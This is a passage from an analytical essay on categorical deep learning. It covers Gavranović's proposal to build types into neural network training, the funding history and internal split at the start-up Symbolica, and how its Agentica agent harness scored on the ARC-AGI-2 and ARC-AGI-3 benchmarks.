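This is strong evidence against the view that a network needs the algebra of proofs in its architecture to do serious mathematics. It is much weaker evidence against formal structure as such, because the results depend on a checker built on that structure. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes new proof automation that works directly in dependent type theory, and argues that better automation makes proofs shorter, which gives AI provers better training data. The British research funder ARIA also backs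 this division of labour between model and checker, and its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* proposes a mathematical toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work.

### Putting types into training

Gavranović would like types to do more than check finished work. In April 2026, he explained that his essay *Types and Neural Networks* grew from a narrow question: how to train a network to generate a dependent pair that is correct by construction (bgavran, 2026). In a dependent pair, the type of the second item depends on the first. For example, if a number n must be paired with a list of n elements, (3, [2, 5, 3]) is valid and (3, [2, 5]) is not.

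According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed's summary of the essay, a language model takes a list of tokens and returns a probability distribution over lists of tokens, without using types. One way to get well-typed code is to let the model write the code, run the compiler and try again after an error. Suppose the program needs either a character, marked Left, or a number, marked Right. An attempt that begins with a square bracket is already wrong, but the model finishes it before the compiler reports the error.

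Constrained decoding avoids the wasted attempt by blocking every token that would cause a type error. If the model gives the bracket a probability of 90%, Left 6% and Right 4%, blocking the bracket leaves Left at 60% and Right at 40%. The result will have the right type, but it may well be meaningless because the model gave both remaining options a low probability. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay *Types and Neural Networks*, bgavran objected that such methods act only while the model is generating and never update its weights.

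His alternative has three trainable parts. One produces probabilities for Left and Right, another a character, and the third a number. Every possible output is well typed, and training can adjust the choice between Left and Right as well as the character or number. A conventional program with an if–then branch can't learn this way, because gradients don't pass through an all-or-nothing decision.

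The essay motivates its approach by comparing GPT-4 and AlphaZero at chess. GPT-4 is rated about 1371 and makes illegal moves in 30% of its games, while AlphaZero is rated above 3400 and never makes an illegal move. AlphaZero has under 60 million parameters and GPT-4, according to the essay, has 1.8 trillion. The essay put this difference at about 30 times, but a reader pointed out that it should be 30,000. The two systems also differ in more than structure, since AlphaZero trained on chess by playing against itself and searches ahead during a game, whereas GPT-4 learned chess from text.

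AlphaZero is close to Sutton's ideal, since it was given the rules of chess but no human strategy. Gavranović says his proposal is compatible with the bitter lesson, and the comparison with AlphaZero gives this some support, because type rules are more like the rules of chess than like advice on how to play well.

A Hacker News commenter, big-chungus4, asked whether the method just compares the model's wrongly typed code with a correct version, which "sounds like the typical training". Another, yorwba, replied that the model would choose only among valid alternatives. This difference is real but smaller than the essay suggests. Ordinary training on well-typed programs already raises the probability of Left wherever Left is correct, so language models learn such choices. With the new method, they would not also have to learn which outputs are impossible. The benefit depends on how often good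 models still make type errors and whether the restricted version trains as efficiently.

TechFeed lists fewer type errors and more efficient learning as expected benefits but gives no measurements. A third commenter, woolion, doubted that the approach would get much attention without a working demonstration, perhaps in Haskell, that produced great results.

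## What Symbolica's record shows

Symbolica, the start-up where Gavranović and Paul Lessard worked on the position paper, raised money in 2024 to turn CDL into commercial models. If the program's bolder claims are right, that work should have produced networks that can do something ordinary ones can't. But the record is hard to interpret because the company began with a different idea and now offers software that runs on other companies' models.

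### From hypergraphs to category theory

George Morgan left Tesla in 2022, after four years, because he disagreed with its emphasis on ever larger driving models. He then founded Symbolica. Goldman (2024) reports in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* that the investor Vinod Khosla gave him $2 million to prove that category theory could bring reasoning to AI. Baez repeated this account in his post about jobs at the company.

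Gavranović and Lessard, by then research leads at Symbolica, corrected it in a comment the next day. They wrote that the seed money had gone into hypergraph rewriting, a different approach to symbolic reasoning. A hypergraph is a network whose links can each join more than two points, and rewriting it means repeatedly replacing one small pattern with another. Symbolica had hoped this would make learning more efficient, but the approach was "eventually shown unviable". The company had turned to CDL only about five months earlier, in late 2023.

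This changes the meaning of Khosla's remark to Goldman that Morgan had "delivered that, very credibly". In Goldman's version, category theory seems to have already passed a practical test. If the correction is right, the seed money was meant for a different idea, which failed.

Khosla's firm led the next round, of $31 million, which Symbolica announced in April 2024. (The $33 million in some reports includes the seed money.) Gavranović and Lessard said that two developments had persuaded the investors, only one of which was the work on CDL. That work consisted of a research roadmap, the position paper and some early progress on the research it called for. The other development was a deep learning model for text that Symbolica's engineers were building, which didn't generate output one token at a time as GPT-style models do. Gavranović and Lessard described the engineers' progress as "independent"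 and gave no test results for the model.

### Promises and hype

Morgan told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer" and that he was "exceedingly confident" it would work. He told VentureBeat that an architecture with reasoning built in would need much less data, and that describing an architecture formally was "a one-way ticket to interpretability". Symbolica planned to release a coding assistant first. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Transformers* (2024) said the assistant would not launch until early 2025 because Symbolica still had to build and train the model.

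Morgan made the most ambitious promise in an interview with Albergotti (2024), in *Early OpenAI investor bets on alternative Sam Altman's approach to AI*. Customers would state their constraints, Symbolica would build an architecture that met them, and "we know it's going to work". His pitch was that the theory can be used to work out which network to build. But a network can meet its constraints and still give useless answers, as the two-pixel layer can. Albergotti added that he hadn't seen the technology and couldn't vouch for it.

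Some category theorists were uneasy about the publicity. Khosla had told Goldman that he didn't understand the position paper, but that "when these really smart people gravitate to an idea, it's an important idea". On the category theorists' chat server, Morgan Rogers responded that he did not want the subject to be "beached by a tech hype tide". Gavranović called this "a justified concern". He said it was easy to overpromise, that he and others at the company were trying hard to keep it grounded, and that the team understood the mathematics even if Khosla didn't.

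An investor who relies on experts' enthusiasm adds no independent judgment of their theory, so the $31 million is little evidence of whether CDL works. Khosla also sounded less certain than Morgan, giving the company a "reasonably good shot". He guessed he had invested in 40 to 50 AI companies since 2012. For someone with that many investments, a one-in-twenty chance of a hundredfold return is a good bet, even though it will probably lose.

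### The split

*Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, February 2025) tells the company's story as "a cautionary tale". According to Baez, Morgan hired category theorists, including Dominic Verity and Neil Ghani, at Gavranović and Lessard's suggestion, but "was never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. Baez says the disagreements continued until Morgan fired some of the category theorists and another resigned, and that nondisclosure agreements stop them from talking about it publicly.

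Baez doesn't say how he knows this, and he mentions that many category theorists who work in AI are his friends. Nobody identifying themselves as a Symbolica spokesperson replied in the comments under his post, so the company's side is missing.

If Baez is right, the CDL team had little more than a year, under a chief executive who preferred another approach. That is a short time to turn a position paper into a product. It is unclear from Baez's account why Morgan was unconvinced. Morgan may never have accepted that hypergraph rewriting was a dead end, or he may have seen disappointing results from the categorical work. Outsiders can't tell, because the people who know whether the team's experiments succeeded have agreed not to talk.

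Some of the research moved outside Symbolica, so the company's fortunes are a poor guide to how the research is going. By the time of Baez's post, Ghani was working with Jules Hedges and others at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE), an ARIA-funded non-profit that applies category theory to checking AI systems. Gavranović has since worked with Hedges on backpropagating to functions, and he publishes his tensor library on his own GitHub account.

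### Agentica and the grid puzzles

Symbolica's current product, Agentica, is an agent harness, meaning software around a language model that lets it run code, call tools and work in steps. Symbolica advertises it as running "on top of any model". The model gets a Python session that stays open, so it can reuse a result several steps later. It can also start other agents and give each of them part of the job.

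The company tested this on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. If the rule is to mirror the picture, for example, an agent might write a program that reverses every row, run it on the pairs it has been given, and revise the program if any output is wrong. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) gives these results for the 120 public puzzles:

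| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per puzzle alone | Cost per puzzle with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

The figure for GPT 5.2 alone covers only 107 of the puzzles, and counting the other 13 as failures would lower it to 53.33%.

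Agentica raised the scores of all three models, at a higher price, but the choice of model mattered more. Switching from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, both with Agentica, raised the score by almost 36 points, while adding Agentica to Opus 4.6 raised it by about 6. The networks that did the reasoning came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Symbolica designed none of their architectures.

The post attributes the gains to the open Python session and the agents' freedom to delegate, not to category theory. Elsewhere, Symbolica links Agentica to category theory through "types and composition", which it calls two of the subject's fundamental building blocks. Programmers use both in any typed language, so the link is too loose to support a claim about how to design neural networks.

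### Thirty-six per cent

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each level is scored on efficiency, by dividing a human benchmark number of actions by the agent's number and squaring the result. An agent that takes 20 actions where the human benchmark is 10 gets 25%.

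Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an unverified score of 36.08% on the 25 public games, using Claude Opus 4.6 with Agentica, for $1,005. The agent passed 113 of 182 levels and finished 7 games. For comparison, the post listed 0.2% for Opus 4.6 without Agentica and 0.3% for GPT 5.4.

The gap is very large, but the numbers appear to come from different tests. The low scores match those on the foundation's official leaderboard at launch, which uses a semi-private set of games. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes the public games as "materially easier" and says it will never officially report scores on them. Its official runs also gave the models no tools and only a short, general prompt, while Agentica's agents could write and run code. The costs aren't comparable either, since the semi-private set has 55 games.

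People also argued about how much help the prompts contained. lairv posted *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* to Hacker News and mentioned the developers' claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the published prompts. The commenter cxdorn, who had worked on early versions of Agentica but not on this solver, answered that the toolkit is general but each application needs its own interface and instructions. Both can be right, but Symbolica earned the 36% with the specialised version, so the score doesn't show how well Agentica would do on an unfamiliar task.

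The foundation had already found that specialised harnesses work very unevenly across games. One harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it. Agentica shows the same pattern, scoring 69.21% on TR87 and 0.22% on BP35.

Other systems have since scored far higher than Agentica. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, developers of other harnesses report up to 100% on the same public games, and one reports 99% for $400. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and 93.8%.

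Scores still depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, scored at most 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also depended on an adapter. But preserving a model's reasoning is useful in any long task, while Chollet's complaint was about instructions written for these games.

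Astra's working notes may matter more to the debate about CDL than its score does. The model invented a compact notation for each game to track objects, rules and plans. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", records two changes, in order, to two coloured mechanisms. Symbolica maintains that a general reasoning engine must combine symbolic and neural intelligence "within the architecture itself". Astra produced useful symbols in its notes, and ARC Prize doesn't credit any special architecture for them. However, such notes aren't guaranteed to be correct, and Symbolica says it wants models whose behaviour has provable properties.

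### The architecture nobody has seen

Symbolica hasn't given up its original aim. It says on its research page that it is designing a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for program synthesis, which means generating a program from a description of what it should do. The programs are supposed to be provably correct. The company concedes that it has not solved general program synthesis and that "success is not guaranteed", and it describes Agentica as its "first steps in this direction". The page gives no test results for the architecture.

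A supporter of CDL can fairly say that none of the agent scores test the theory. Agentica's 36% is not evidence for or against networks built around folds, and a score of zero would not have been either. The company's failure would not refute the mathematics, since businesses change direction because of money, management or competition. The sceptic who bet in 2024 against Symbolica having much commercial success could be right even if the theory is sound.

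Critics can answer that the missing results are evidence too. Symbolica had $31 million, two of the position paper's authors and other specialists in the field. A convincing demonstration needn't have been large, since the transformers that failed to learn to add 1 to a binary number were very small. A categorical network of similar size that learned the task from the same examples, and got 111 right, would have taken little compute to train. Publishing that result would also have helped the company recruit and raise money.

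The lack of even a small result like this counts against Morgan's promise that Symbolica could turn a customer's constraints into an architecture and know that it would work. It counts less against the theory, because the CDL team may have had barely a year and a private company doesn't have to publish its experiments.
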